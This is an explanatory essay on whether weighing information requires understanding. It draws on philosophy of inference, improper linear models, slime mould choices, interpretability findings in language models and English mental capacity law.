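Smithies starts with an example of what people ordinarily count as knowledge. You know that a friend will cancel tomorrow's bike ride if it rains, and you hear a forecast of rain. You realise at once that the ride is off, without first recalling what you know about your friend. You might even go to bed wondering about it and wake up knowing. In either case, you know only because you know your friend's habits, and a guess about them would not have been enough. Smithies concludes that you inferred that the ride is off, though you never considered whether your premises supported that conclusion.

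He also describes a toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!", and a dog that grabs a ball to play when it hears who has arrived. Presumably neither has the concept of one thing supporting another. But both seem to know who is there, and it is hard to see how they could know it without inferring it.

Boghossian would answer that we don't hold toddlers or dogs responsible for their reasoning. Smithies objects that we don't hold them responsible for their actions either, yet they plainly act for reasons. A toddler can choose chocolate ice cream because she likes it. He suggests that responsibility requires an ability to reflect on one's reasons, which is more than it takes to have them. If he is right, the monkeys in Yang and Shadlen's experiment could have weighed the shapes without being responsible for how well they did it.

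Smithies also rejects the tennis example that made Boghossian hopeful about the regress. He replies that the player must combine his general intention with his belief that the ball is coming to his left, and that this step has the form of an inference even though the player has no time to think it through.

Boghossian introduced the taking condition to separate inference from association, but it may not even do that. Smithies imagines that the depressive does take his having fun to support the conclusion that the world is full of suffering, and that these thoughts then make him believe, by association rather than inference, that he is the King of Spain. The same thoughts could lead by the same sort of association to the belief that the world is full of suffering, and he would then meet the taking condition without having inferred anything. He would lack the right kind of causal connection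 between his thoughts. There is no agreed account of what that connection is, and Boghossian admits that the taking condition doesn't provide one.

Hlobil's argument from absurd remarks still needs an answer. In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) accept that it is irrational to infer something while thinking that the premises don't support it, but they explain this without any taking. It is just as irrational to believe that a patient has a clot while believing that there is no reason to think so. Yet believing something can't require a further belief that there is reason to believe it, because that belief would require another, and so on endlessly. So it can be irrational to hold two states of mind together even when neither contains the denial of the other.

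McHugh and Way concede that a person who infers a conclusion treats the premises as if they supported it, which means handling them in a way that would be appropriate only if they did. She is also committed to the premises supporting the conclusion, in the sense that it would be irrational for her to draw it while denying or doubting that they do. But she can treat the premises as support without representing them as support.

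The scoring sheet seems to treat the previous clot as support in roughly this sense, since adding points for it would be inappropriate if it had no bearing on clots. McHugh and Way don't draw that conclusion. They are writing about people's reasoning, which they accept has an aim, and the sheet has none. Their argument removes one reason for denying that the sheet weighs anything, but it doesn't show that the sheet does.

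### Predictions from crude sums

One such case comes from psychology. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes compared people's predictions with those of linear models, which multiply each piece of information, or cue, by a weight and add up the results. In a proper linear model, a statistical procedure chooses the weights that best fit known outcomes. In an improper one, the weights are set some other way, such as by guessing, using random numbers, or making them all equal.

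Dawes reports five comparisons he made with a colleague, Corrigan. In one, 29 clinical psychologists used personality-test scores to predict which of 861 psychiatric patients would later be diagnosed with psychosis and which with neurosis. In two others, students at Illinois and Oregon predicted the first-year grades of 90 graduate students from ten measures, including test scores and peer ratings. In the fourth, an admissions committee rated applicants, and Dawes compared its ratings with those their teachers gave them years later. In the last, people estimated values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses based on size, shape and greyness. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

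| What people predicted | Average judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades (Illinois judges) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Grades (Oregon judges) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later ratings by teachers | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Values of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not given |

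Equal weights beat the average judge in all five studies. They also beat the statistically fitted weights in three of the four studies where Dawes gives a figure for new cases. Only five of the 29 psychologists did better than equal weights, and none of the Illinois judges did. The figure for the admissions committee is less reliable than the rest because it comes from only 23 students. Dawes's general claim covers only predictions in which the person and the formula start from the same recorded information, so it doesn't apply to a doctor who notices something that wasn't recorded.

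Crude weights work because the exact weights matter less than one would expect, as long as every cue counts in the right direction. If two cues are uncorrelated and have the same spread, a sum that counts the first double still has a correlation of .80 with a sum that counts the second double. People are poor at combining unlike things. Few of us know whether 70 extra points on an admissions test should make up for a grade average that is 0.4 lower, and our answers shift with irrelevant details. The "model of the judge" in the table is an equation fitted to the judges' own predictions, and it predicted better than they did in every study. Random weights did about as well on average, so the judges' particular weights can't have contributed much, although researchers first thought that the equation captured the judges' wisdom and left out their inconsistency.

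An equation that reproduces people's judgements need not describe how they think. Dawes borrows the psychologist Hoffman's word "paramorphic" for an equation that does this even though the people don't compute a weighted sum, even implicitly. So a weighted sum that fits a doctor's decisions is weak evidence that she adds anything up, although a formula that replaces her does compute the sum.

An equal-weights formula still weighs by the definition used here. If an applicant is far above average on the test and slightly below average in grades, the test counts for more than the grades. On Boghossian's standard, the designer of a scoring sheet does the weighing when she decides how many points each fact deserves. Nobody made that decision for the formulas with random weights, so if the cues are weighed at all, the sum weighs them.

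People still did much of the understanding. They chose the cues and decided in advance whether each should count for or against. Dawes thinks experts excel at this, and he cites a study by Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Doctors examined biopsies, recorded a number of features and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a statistical model using the features they had recorded did predict survival. The doctors knew which features to look for but combined them poorly. Bishop and Trout make the same point: a bright eight-year-old could apply some of the formulas that outdo experts, but discovering those formulas takes expertise.

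Holt, a critic of this research, suggested that clinical judgment may be more about understanding than predicting. Dawes reasonably answers that understanding something should bring some ability to predict it, and the experts did have some. The evidence shows that a system that understands nothing can do one part of their job better than they can, once someone who understands the subject has set it up.

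Dawes also describes the kind of decision about values that Wellman thought no formula could make. In the 1970s officials and their critics in Denver argued over which bullets the police should carry. They cared about stopping an attacker, about serious injuries and about harm to bystanders, but couldn't agree on how much each should count. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, gave the three equal weights and had ballistics experts rate the bullets. The winner stopped attackers better than the standard bullet and was less likely to injure people, and the city adopted it. This is a weaker reply to Wellman than it looks, because a bullet that is better in every respect wins whatever the weights are. The weights mattered only for choosing among the eight bullets that no other bullet beat in every respect, and for that choice equal weights are as arbitrary as any others.

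### A cell that trades food against light

Nobody chose the cues that the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* responds to. It is a single giant cell with no nervous system, and it spreads out in search of food. Light damages it. In *Food quality and the risk of light exposure affect patch‐choice decisions*, Latty and Beekman (2010) offered slime moulds two patches of food of different quality. When both patches were in the shade, every slime mould chose the richer one, however small the difference and whether or not it was starving. When only the richer patch was lit, the slime moulds went into the light if that patch was much richer, but chose the poorer food in the shade if the difference was small. In a later review, *Brainless but Multi-Headed*, Beekman and Latty (2015) write that food has to be five times as concentrated before a slime mould will feed on it in the light.

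Biologists partly understand how this happens. Each region of the cell pulses, faster where it touches something attractive and slower where it touches something repellent. Fluid streams faster through veins that lead to food, and these veins thicken while the others thin. If light slows the pulsing, as repellent substances do, then food and light change the pulse rate in opposite directions. Beekman and Latty add that nobody yet clearly understands how the pulses produce a choice.

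The slime mould's choices are not always consistent. Adding a third food that is worse than the other two can change which of those two it prefers, as also happens with people, birds and bees. Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, trace this to how the veins grow. Once one vein has begun to thicken, a vein to better food has difficulty getting established. The cell may therefore settle on whichever patch's vein first reaches some threshold, without comparing the patches. This makes it doubtful that the slime mould weighs one patch against another. It could still weigh food against light within each patch, since both would affect how fast that patch's vein grows.

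### Competence without comprehension

In *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the phrase "competence without comprehension" for what he thinks Charles Darwin and Alan Turing both discovered. Before computing machines, "computers" were clerks who calculated tables for navigation and gunnery, and they had to understand mathematics. Turing broke their work into steps so simple that a machine could carry them out without knowing what arithmetic is. Darwin had already explained how natural selection, which understands nothing, could produce organisms that look expertly designed.

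Darwin's half of the comparison matters more here, because a critic can always credit the competence of a formula or a calculating machine to the people who built it. Dennett replies that machines can learn and improve their own design, so human designers are not needed at every stage. The slime mould is a simpler answer. Its way of weighing food against light presumably evolved, in which case nobody at any stage understood why a cell should put up with some light to get much better food.

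But Dennett thinks such systems have some understanding. He says that a computer's processor "sorta understands" addition, because it reliably adds when called on to do so. He sees no principled line above which true comprehension begins. In his view, a small child only sorta understands her own sentence "Daddy is a doctor", and enough simple parts, stacked in layers, can form something that deserves to be called comprehending. In a talk published by Big Think, he describes comprehension as an effect of many competences, not an independent source of them. On his account, the scoring sheet and the slime mould would weigh things with very little understanding, and a doctor's understanding would be made of simpler abilities like theirs.

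### Whether "weigh" is only a figure of speech

A critic can say that a slime mould "weighs" food against light only in the sense that a river "looks for" the easiest way to the sea, which nobody takes literally. The fact that biologists call the slime mould's behaviour decision-making doesn't refute this. The review *Thoughts from the forest floor* counts any selection among alternatives as a decision if it depends on features that the organism can perceive, and deliberately makes no assumptions about what goes on inside the organism.

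The best reply is that weighing can be tested whatever we call it. An experimenter can keep one option fixed and improve the other until the choice switches, then add a drawback to the improved option and see whether the switch takes a larger improvement. A cell that always fled light would be using information about light without weighing it, because no amount of food could outbalance the light. A cell indifferent to light would always go to the richer food. Latty and Beekman's slime moulds chose the richer food for any advantage in quality when it was in the shade, but only for a large advantage when it was in the light. That is literally what it means for one thing to outbalance another. If "weigh" is a metaphor here, it is also a metaphor when we apply it to a doctor. The experiment did leave half of the test undone, since it varied the quality of the food by degrees but compared only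 light with shade. If the moulds weigh food against light, brighter light should require still richer food.

The test leaves out what makes something information. A marble held between two springs settles at a point that depends by degrees on both, but nobody would say it weighs information about them. The slime mould has a stronger claim to weigh information. As *Decision Making in Plants* explains, its pulses carry information about food to parts of the cell too far away to detect the food's chemicals, so those parts respond to a signal rather than to the food itself. The case is less clear for light, which injures the cell directly. On the scoring sheet, a tick stands for a swollen leg only because the nurse uses it that way.

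Passing the test also doesn't make a choice justified or unjustified. Siegel's diner can be unreasonable if her enemy's tastes put her off the pizza, but a slime mould that picks the worse patch is not unreasonable in that sense. Siegel sets aside processes that have no bearing on how rational a person is, such as the early stages of vision.

A system could also pass even if its weights never changed when they should. For example, the scoring sheet gives a normal heart rate the same points whether or not the patient takes a beta-blocker.

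## The view that understanding is an organised way of using information

A third view holds that a doctor's understanding of heart rates consists in the many connected ways she can use them. The scoring sheet can only add points for a heart rate, so it weighs the heart rate with almost no understanding of it. Some philosophers say that a decider must understand information before it can weigh it, and their critics say that understanding is an extra that may improve the weighing. On the third view, both sides are mistaken in treating understanding as separate from the use of information.

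### Understanding as a set of abilities

Ludwig Wittgenstein described understanding as "seeing connections". He also thought that the meaning of a word can be identified with its use, and Chen and colleagues describe how others extended this idea to understanding. On this view, someone understands the word "bottle" if she can use it appropriately in different contexts, regardless of what is in her head. For James Woodward, grasping how things are connected means being able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

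According to Alison Hills's *Understanding Why* (2015), someone who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, explain it in her own words, draw the conclusion from the relevant facts, and draw the right conclusion when the facts are somewhat different. A student who has memorised the sentence "a normal heart rate is less reassuring in a patient on beta-blockers" knows something true. But if she can't work out that a fast pulse is weaker evidence of a clot in a patient whose thyroid disease speeds up the heart, she doesn't yet understand why the sentence is true.

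An account like this avoids the Tortoise's regress. The Tortoise could turn every belief about support into one more premise, but an ability to draw conclusions isn't a premise, and nobody needs a further belief to apply it. Boghossian's objection to a similar proposal was that a mere disposition can't distinguish inference from one thought regularly triggering another, as happens in his example of the depressive. A defender of the third view can reply that the depressive's habit is isolated. Presumably nothing he learned about fun would weaken it, and it doesn't help him answer any other question.

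Many people will feel that Hills's list tells us how to test for understanding, not what understanding is. A correct answer can come from the wrong source. Chen and colleagues point out that AI models often do well on familiar tests and then struggle when the questions change slightly, and the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up all its replies in a table. But encoding the right information isn't enough either. If brain research showed that a man's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, and he still regularly misapplied the law, we would hesitate to say he understood it. The third view is most plausible if it says that understanding requires an internal organisation that the system uses in many different tasks.

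Some people would say that even this account leaves out experience. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and then sees a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. She now seems to understand the difference much better. An ability account can explain the improvement if it comes from being able to answer new questions, such as how many Earths would fit across the Sun. But if the experience matters in itself, no list of abilities will be complete. There is no widely accepted way to measure experience, so it is hard to see how to settle this.

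### Which system, and what it is supposed to understand

Chen and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target. People easily forget to specify the system. "Language models understand medicine" is about a whole class of systems, while "Claude Opus 4.8 understands how heart rate bears on pulmonary embolism" is about one trained model. The second claim might be false of the model alone but true of the model with a calculator and a medical database. The system can also be a group: the scoring sheet understands hardly anything about clots, but the nurse, the sheet and its designer may together understand a good deal.

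A claim also has to match its evidence. In one example, four scientists disagree about whether an AI system understands anxiety. One looked at its internal representations, another at its test scores, a third at its training history, and the fourth at whether it has any experience of anxiety. They could agree on every fact and still disagree, because each has a different idea of what understanding is.

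Sometimes the solution is to make a narrower claim about what a model can do. Chen and colleagues mention a model trained on taxi routes that predicted new routes well, although the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets. It makes sense to say that the model can predict routes, but not that it understands the city's layout. Similarly, a language model that recommends the right drug for most patients may not understand what a heart rate is.

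### A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) apply the idea of seeing connections to what researchers have found inside language models. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, each building on the one before, and say what internal structure each needs.

| Kind of understanding | What the system connects | Structure inside the model | Main example |
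|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing | A feature | The Golden Gate Bridge |
| State of the world | Things and the facts about them | Links between features, or a record that changes with events | The board in a game of Othello |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A circuit that carries out the rule | Addition on a circle |

The activity in one layer of a model is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A feature is a direction in that space, and the further the point lies along it, the more active the feature is. Models seem to fit in far more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. As a result, a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers can't simply read off what it stands for.

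Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, separated the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity of the model's middle layer as

activity ≈ baseline + f₁ × direction₁ + f₂ × direction₂ + …

where each f is the strength of one feature. Training penalised the second network for inaccurate reconstructions and for using many features at once. The largest version had about 34 million features to choose from, but on average it used fewer than 300 for any one token. It reproduced at least 65% of the variation in the layer's activity, so it left a good deal out.

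This procedure doesn't label the features, so the researchers worked out what each one stood for by looking at the texts that activated it. One feature was most active when the text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 of its activations for how well the text fitted this description, and the texts with the strongest activations fitted it very well. The feature was also the most active one, on average, for the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. It responded to pictures of the bridge too, although the autoencoder had learned only from text.

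The match is much looser when the feature is weakly active, since it then also responds to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, notes by an outside reader, objects that most texts activating the feature have nothing to do with the bridge, so naming it after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues accept that weak activations are less specific but point out that the strongest ones have the most effect on what the model does. The name therefore fits only when the feature is strongly active.

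So far, this is only a correlation. The feature could be like the amber lamp on the hospital computer, which lights up with the total but doesn't change any recommendation. To test this, the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum while the model answered questions. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally replies that it has none, but with the feature turned up, it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour and towers. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to such a version, and *Golden Gate Claude* describes how its answers kept turning to the bridge.

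The feature is not like the lamp, because making the lamp brighter would change nothing at the hospital. The researchers had interpreted the feature from texts in which it was active, then switched it on in conversations where it would have been inactive. The kind of change this produced also matters, because if they had misinterpreted the feature, the model might have talked about something else, or talked nonsense.

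The test sets the feature to ten times its maximum, far outside the normal range, so the result is weak evidence of how much the feature contributes to ordinary answers. A model that brings up a bridge in every conversation also shows little understanding of bridges. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) calls these experiments "qualitative".

Another feature in the same study provides better evidence. It is active when code adds numbers, even if a function adds only by calling another function that does. Templeton and colleagues increased the feature's activation while the model was reading a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model then gave the output as 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. This one change altered both the answer and the explanation, and the two still agreed. That is what we would expect if the model used the same representation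 for both tasks, as the third view requires.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that such features serve many of the functions that concepts serve in people. But *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that language models rely on verbal associations far more than people do when listing the properties of abstract concepts, and that larger models are not clearly better in this respect. According to one well-known theory, understanding a concept requires being able to simulate physical experiences internally. If so, a feature that connects words in six languages with pictures could still fall short of a concept.

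### Keeping track of a changing board

A model can store the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball as a link between two features, which makes "basketball" more active whenever "Michael Jordan" is. A sceptic could call this word association, but that description is harder to apply to Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board. A single move in Othello can flip many of the opponent's discs, so knowing who placed a disc is not enough to tell its colour. The model's moves were still almost all legal, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had left out of its training.

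Li and colleagues then trained probes, which are small separate networks, to predict what was on each square from the model's internal activity. The best probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. But a complicated probe may find a pattern that the model never uses. Beckmann and Queloz compare this with a climate simulation in which an expert program could pick out the jet streams, though nobody would say that the simulation understands them. Nanda and colleagues weakened this objection by showing that very simple probes work almost perfectly if they classify pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

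Both teams also changed the model's internal record of a disc without changing the list of moves, and the model proposed moves that were legal only on the altered board. This is a stricter test than turning up the bridge feature, because the rules of Othello determine in advance which moves should become legal. The result shows that the model's moves depend on an organised record of the whole position. But Othello is a simple case, with only 64 squares and no hidden information. Even so, the model seemed to rely less on its record near the end of the game, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb were enough.

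### From memorised sums to a rule

Beckmann and Queloz's clearest example of principled understanding involves grokking. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. After much more of the same training, it starts to get the new ones right too.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what happens inside a small network that learns to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock, except that the count returns to 0 after 112. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13. The network soon got all its training sums right but still failed on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

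The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. To add a and b, it in effect turns through one angle and then the other, and it scores each possible answer c by how close c comes to the place where it ends up. Leaving out how strongly each term counts, the score is

score(c) = sum over five values of k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Each k is a speed of rotation. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, 13. With k = 1, the wrong answer 12 scores 0.998, barely less than 13. With a faster rotation, say k = 30, 12 scores only about −0.10, but 28 scores 0.99. Only 13 scores 1 at every speed, so it has the highest total when the scores are added up.

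The researchers also tested how the rule developed. At different points in training, they switched off the parts of the network that carry out the rule and, separately, everything else. They found that the rule was forming gradually while the network's accuracy on new sums was still poor. Training included a penalty for large weights, which favours compact solutions. The jump in accuracy, which looked like sudden insight, came at the end of this gradual process, when the penalty removed the memorised answers.

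Beckmann and Queloz say that this circuit meets the main conditions that philosophers set for explanatory understanding, because it brings many facts under one true principle and handles new cases. That seems too generous. A pocket calculator also follows a compact rule that works for new sums, and few people would say it understands addition. Unlike the calculator, the network found its rule by itself, but that is about how it got the ability, not what it can do. The network can't explain a sum, spot somebody else's mistake or use the rule for subtraction, so it has only part of what Hills asks for. It may be reasonable to say that it understands sums modulo 113 to a small degree, but it isn't reasonable to say that it understands arithmetic.

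The network's rule is also fixed once training ends. Beckmann and Queloz doubt that language models are good at finding new principles on the spot, and they cite the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The puzzle evidence is now out of date. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had scored 3% on the second version of the test, but later models have scored far higher.

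### Good and bad mechanisms in the same model

A model that has learned a general rule doesn't necessarily rely on it. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run at the same time, from memorised text and crude shortcuts to features and circuits like the ones above. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the total at about 92 while others work out the last digit, and together they produce 95.

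A worse mechanism sometimes overrides a better one in the same model. Researchers found a circuit that correctly follows the logical form of simple arguments, whatever the arguments are about. But the models were less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruits, because mechanisms that respond to how plausible the statements are outweighed the logical circuit. Merullo and colleagues separated some of these mechanisms by removing the parts of a model that matter only for a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but mostly kept its ability to reason logically.

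Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people also use shortcuts, but they think people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases. Whether or not current models can do this, we can't tell from a correct answer which mechanism produced it. A model could have a good representation of how beta-blockers affect the heart and still recommend the drug because of the words "previous clot". To establish which happened in a given case, researchers have to run experiments on how models weigh competing inputs.

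Beckmann and Queloz also insist that findings like these bear on understanding only when combined with a theory of what understanding is. The trigonometry in the addition circuit, for example, is evidence of understanding if understanding consists in connecting many facts through one principle. Someone who thinks that understanding requires conscious experience can accept every result and still not be persuaded that the network understands. Defenders of the third view therefore have to argue for their account of understanding as well as point to discoveries about mechanisms.

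### Correct definitions and wrong examples

If understanding is organised use, it matters whether a system's abilities are consistent with one another. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) found in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that the abilities of these models often aren't. When asked what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, GPT-4o explained correctly that alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem in that scheme with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

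"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define the form wrongly and make the same mistake when writing one. A few well-chosen questions are therefore enough to show that a person has the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers those questions correctly but makes mistakes elsewhere that no person who had answered them correctly would make. The name comes from the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

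The paper tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% at editing one. The published failure rate for judging whether an example fits the concept is 55%, but this figure is doubled so that guessing counts as 100%, and the models were actually wrong a little over a quarter of the time. The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* undoes the same doubling in the paper's other tests. In one of these, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was. After the correction, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini about 2%.

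Mancoridis and colleagues use examples to argue that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes. Giving people the same tasks and measuring how often they fail would be stronger evidence. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates can't be applied to the much more capable models of late 2026.

Later work has found similar gaps, though not in every test. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what a character in a story knows or believes with how well they use this to predict or judge the character's behaviour. On one set of stories, a Llama model got 99.4% of the recognition questions right but 27.5% of the questions about behaviour. On another set, the gap was never more than 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, a Qwen model did better at the more applied task. *Large Language Models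 Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes models that wrote down what was wrong with a falsified definition and then accepted it anyway. In Heston and Hwang's study, Claude Opus 4.8 listed the points of the Geneva score perfectly but often got the totals wrong.

None of this refutes the view that understanding consists in abilities. Mancoridis and colleagues say that to understand a concept is to tell correctly, for every relevant piece of text, whether it is a valid use of the concept, which is an ability. Their results show that one ability is poor evidence of another in a language model, even if it is good evidence in a person. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) therefore suggests that the models may have a genuine but different form of understanding, in which explaining, doing and finding errors are less closely connected. But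 on the third view those connections are part of what understanding is, so a model that defines a concept with one mechanism and applies it with another, unrelated one understands it less well than a model that uses the same representation for both.

When a system shows some of the abilities involved in understanding but not others, how much less it understands depends on the reason for the gap. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible explanations for such gaps in reasoning about other minds: the model lacks the ability, it has the ability but doesn't use it unprompted, or it represents the right information but doesn't connect it to its choice of action. Prompts that tell a model to think about what the other person believes often help, which favours the second explanation in those cases. A model like that could explain what beta-blockers do to the pulse if asked, but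 still give a normal heart rate its full weight as evidence when assessing a patient who takes them.

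## Whether understanding and weighing come apart in people

People, too, can explain a fact correctly and then decide as if they had never heard it. Courts in England and Wales face this problem when, for example, a family and a hospital disagree over whether a patient with dementia can decide where to live. Their judgments describe many people who understand information but can't weigh it. The judgments are a poor source of evidence for the reverse, weighing without understanding. The best-known evidence for that comes from a card game.

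### The legal test

Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, people are unable to make a decision if they can't understand the relevant information, retain it, "use or weigh" it in deciding, or communicate their decision. Any one of these failures is enough for a person to lack capacity, but under section 2 it must result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Courts presume that adults have capacity until someone proves otherwise, and an unwise decision doesn't prove that they lack it.

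To have legal capacity, people need only be able to understand the main facts in broad terms, according to *Insights on Insight* (Gounder, 2026), an article on capacity law in Britain and Australia. They don't have to weigh those facts carefully or reach a sensible conclusion. The test also concerns what people can do, whether or not they do it, so someone who could understand the risks of an operation but would rather not hear about them can still have the capacity to refuse it.

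According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person must first comprehend the information, then remember it for long enough, and then use and weigh it. This order suggests that weighing depends on understanding, but section 3 of the Act only lists the abilities.

### Understanding without being able to use it

The Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, considered whether understanding should be enough. Its 1993 consultation paper on medical treatment, *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision-Making*, discussed adding a test of whether the patient could make a "true choice". Its final report in 1995 dropped that phrase and instead required people to be able to use the information. In *Broad concepts and messy realities*, Kim, Kane and colleagues (2021) quote the Commission's explanation that some conditions lead people who can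 absorb information to decisions "unconnected to the information or their understanding of it". The Commission's example was a person with anorexia who always decides not to eat. She may know exactly what starvation does to the body, but if she would decide the same whatever her doctors told her, she isn't using the information.

Other people understand information but can't believe it. The Commission cited *Re C* on this point. C, a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia, refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous foot. Mr Justice Thorpe described three stages in a decision: taking in and retaining the information, believing it, and weighing it. C had delusions, including that he had an international career in medicine. But Thorpe found that C had understood what the doctors told him and that "in his own way he believes it", so he was entitled to refuse.

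### Whether people can weigh what they don't believe

Later judges made belief part of the test. In *Re MM* (2007), Mr Justice Munby said that people who don't believe a piece of information don't really understand it and can't use or weigh it. Courts in England relied on this until the Court of Appeal's decision in *Thirumalesh Chellamal Hemachandran v Sudiksha Thirumalesh (Deceased)* (2024).

Sudiksha Thirumalesh was 19 and had spent a year in intensive care with a rare mitochondrial disease. Her doctors thought she was dying and wanted to move her to palliative care. She knew what they thought but didn't believe them, and hoped to live long enough to have an experimental treatment abroad. She said she wanted to "die trying to live". In August 2023 a judge ruled that she lacked capacity because she couldn't use or weigh a prognosis she didn't believe. Two psychiatrists who had met her thought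 she had capacity, though one of them had at first concluded that she didn't, before he could speak to her. She died about five weeks after the ruling, and her parents appealed.

They won the appeal. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity*, by a barrister who took part in it, reproduces Lady Justice King's main reasons. She held that the Act doesn't require belief. Disbelief may show that someone can't understand or weigh information, but it doesn't always. She thought a separate test of belief would either repeat what the Act already says or wrongly change it.

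This seems right about weighing as well as about the law. Disbelief can be a result of weighing. A juror may weigh a witness's testimony against everything else she has heard, decide that the witness is lying, and so give the testimony no weight. Sudiksha may have weighed her doctors' prognosis against her confidence in her own resilience and the views of a family she trusted. Even if she got the weights badly wrong, that would not show that she was unable to weigh.

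King contrasted her case with that of XB, a man with severe schizophrenia and dangerously high blood pressure. He understood what high blood pressure is and what it can do, but he thought the staff were lying about his diagnosis in order to harm or control him. The judge in his case found that he couldn't weigh the benefits and risks of treatment. Gounder argues that this finding should rest on XB's delusions, since plenty of people refuse to believe they have high blood pressure and can still make decisions about it. The delusions matter because they would have led him to dismiss any new evidence. If the staff had taken another blood pressure reading, he would presumably have thought they were lying about that too.

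Gounder wants courts to be more careful with "insight", a clinical word for whether patients accept that they are ill and need treatment. A patient may lack insight because of a delusion, poor education, a bad experience with doctors or simple disagreement. In *CT* (2025), Mrs Justice Theis told assessors who refer to a lack of insight to record what they mean by it and how it affects the person's ability to decide.

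### What courts count as understanding and as weighing

For *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice* (2021), Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues read every published judgment they could find that explained why somebody had or lacked capacity. Nearly all of the 131 judgments came from the Court of Protection, the specialist court for these disputes. They found 1,416 passages giving a reason and sorted them into nine categories. Two researchers independently sorted the same 138 passages, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

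The table shows how often each kind of reason appeared in passages that explicitly mentioned understanding, and in passages that mentioned using or weighing. Some passages count more than once, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Ability given as the reason | Understanding | Using or weighing |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping information or concepts | 43% | 7% |
| Appreciating, or applying information to oneself | 42% | 45% |
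| Remembering | 9% | 4% |
| Imagining or thinking abstractly | 7% | 11% |
| Reasoning | 4% | 32% |
| Valuing or caring | 1% | 8% |
| Giving coherent reasons | 1% | 3% |
| Thinking a decision through without acting on impulse | 1% | 4% |
| Having a stable preference | under 1% | 1% |

Courts usually treat grasping as part of understanding, and reasoning as part of weighing, but appreciation makes up almost the same share of each. One patient, for example, believed that "screen things" had put a tumour in her body to make the doctors say she needed an operation. She might still know what a tumour is. Kim and colleagues point out that one assessor could say that someone like her fails to understand, and another could cite the same delusion as a failure to weigh. In 42% of all the passages, the court didn't link the reason to any of the abilities in the Act. The judgments are therefore weak evidence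 that understanding and weighing are separate abilities, even though the Act lists them separately.

Kim and colleagues propose using "understanding" only for grasping information intellectually, and counting appreciation, imagination and most of the rest as parts of using or weighing. Assessors would then have to say which part had failed. They think this would also help people decide for themselves. For example, someone with a learning disability may grasp that she might move to a new home but be unable to imagine living there, and a trial stay could solve that problem.

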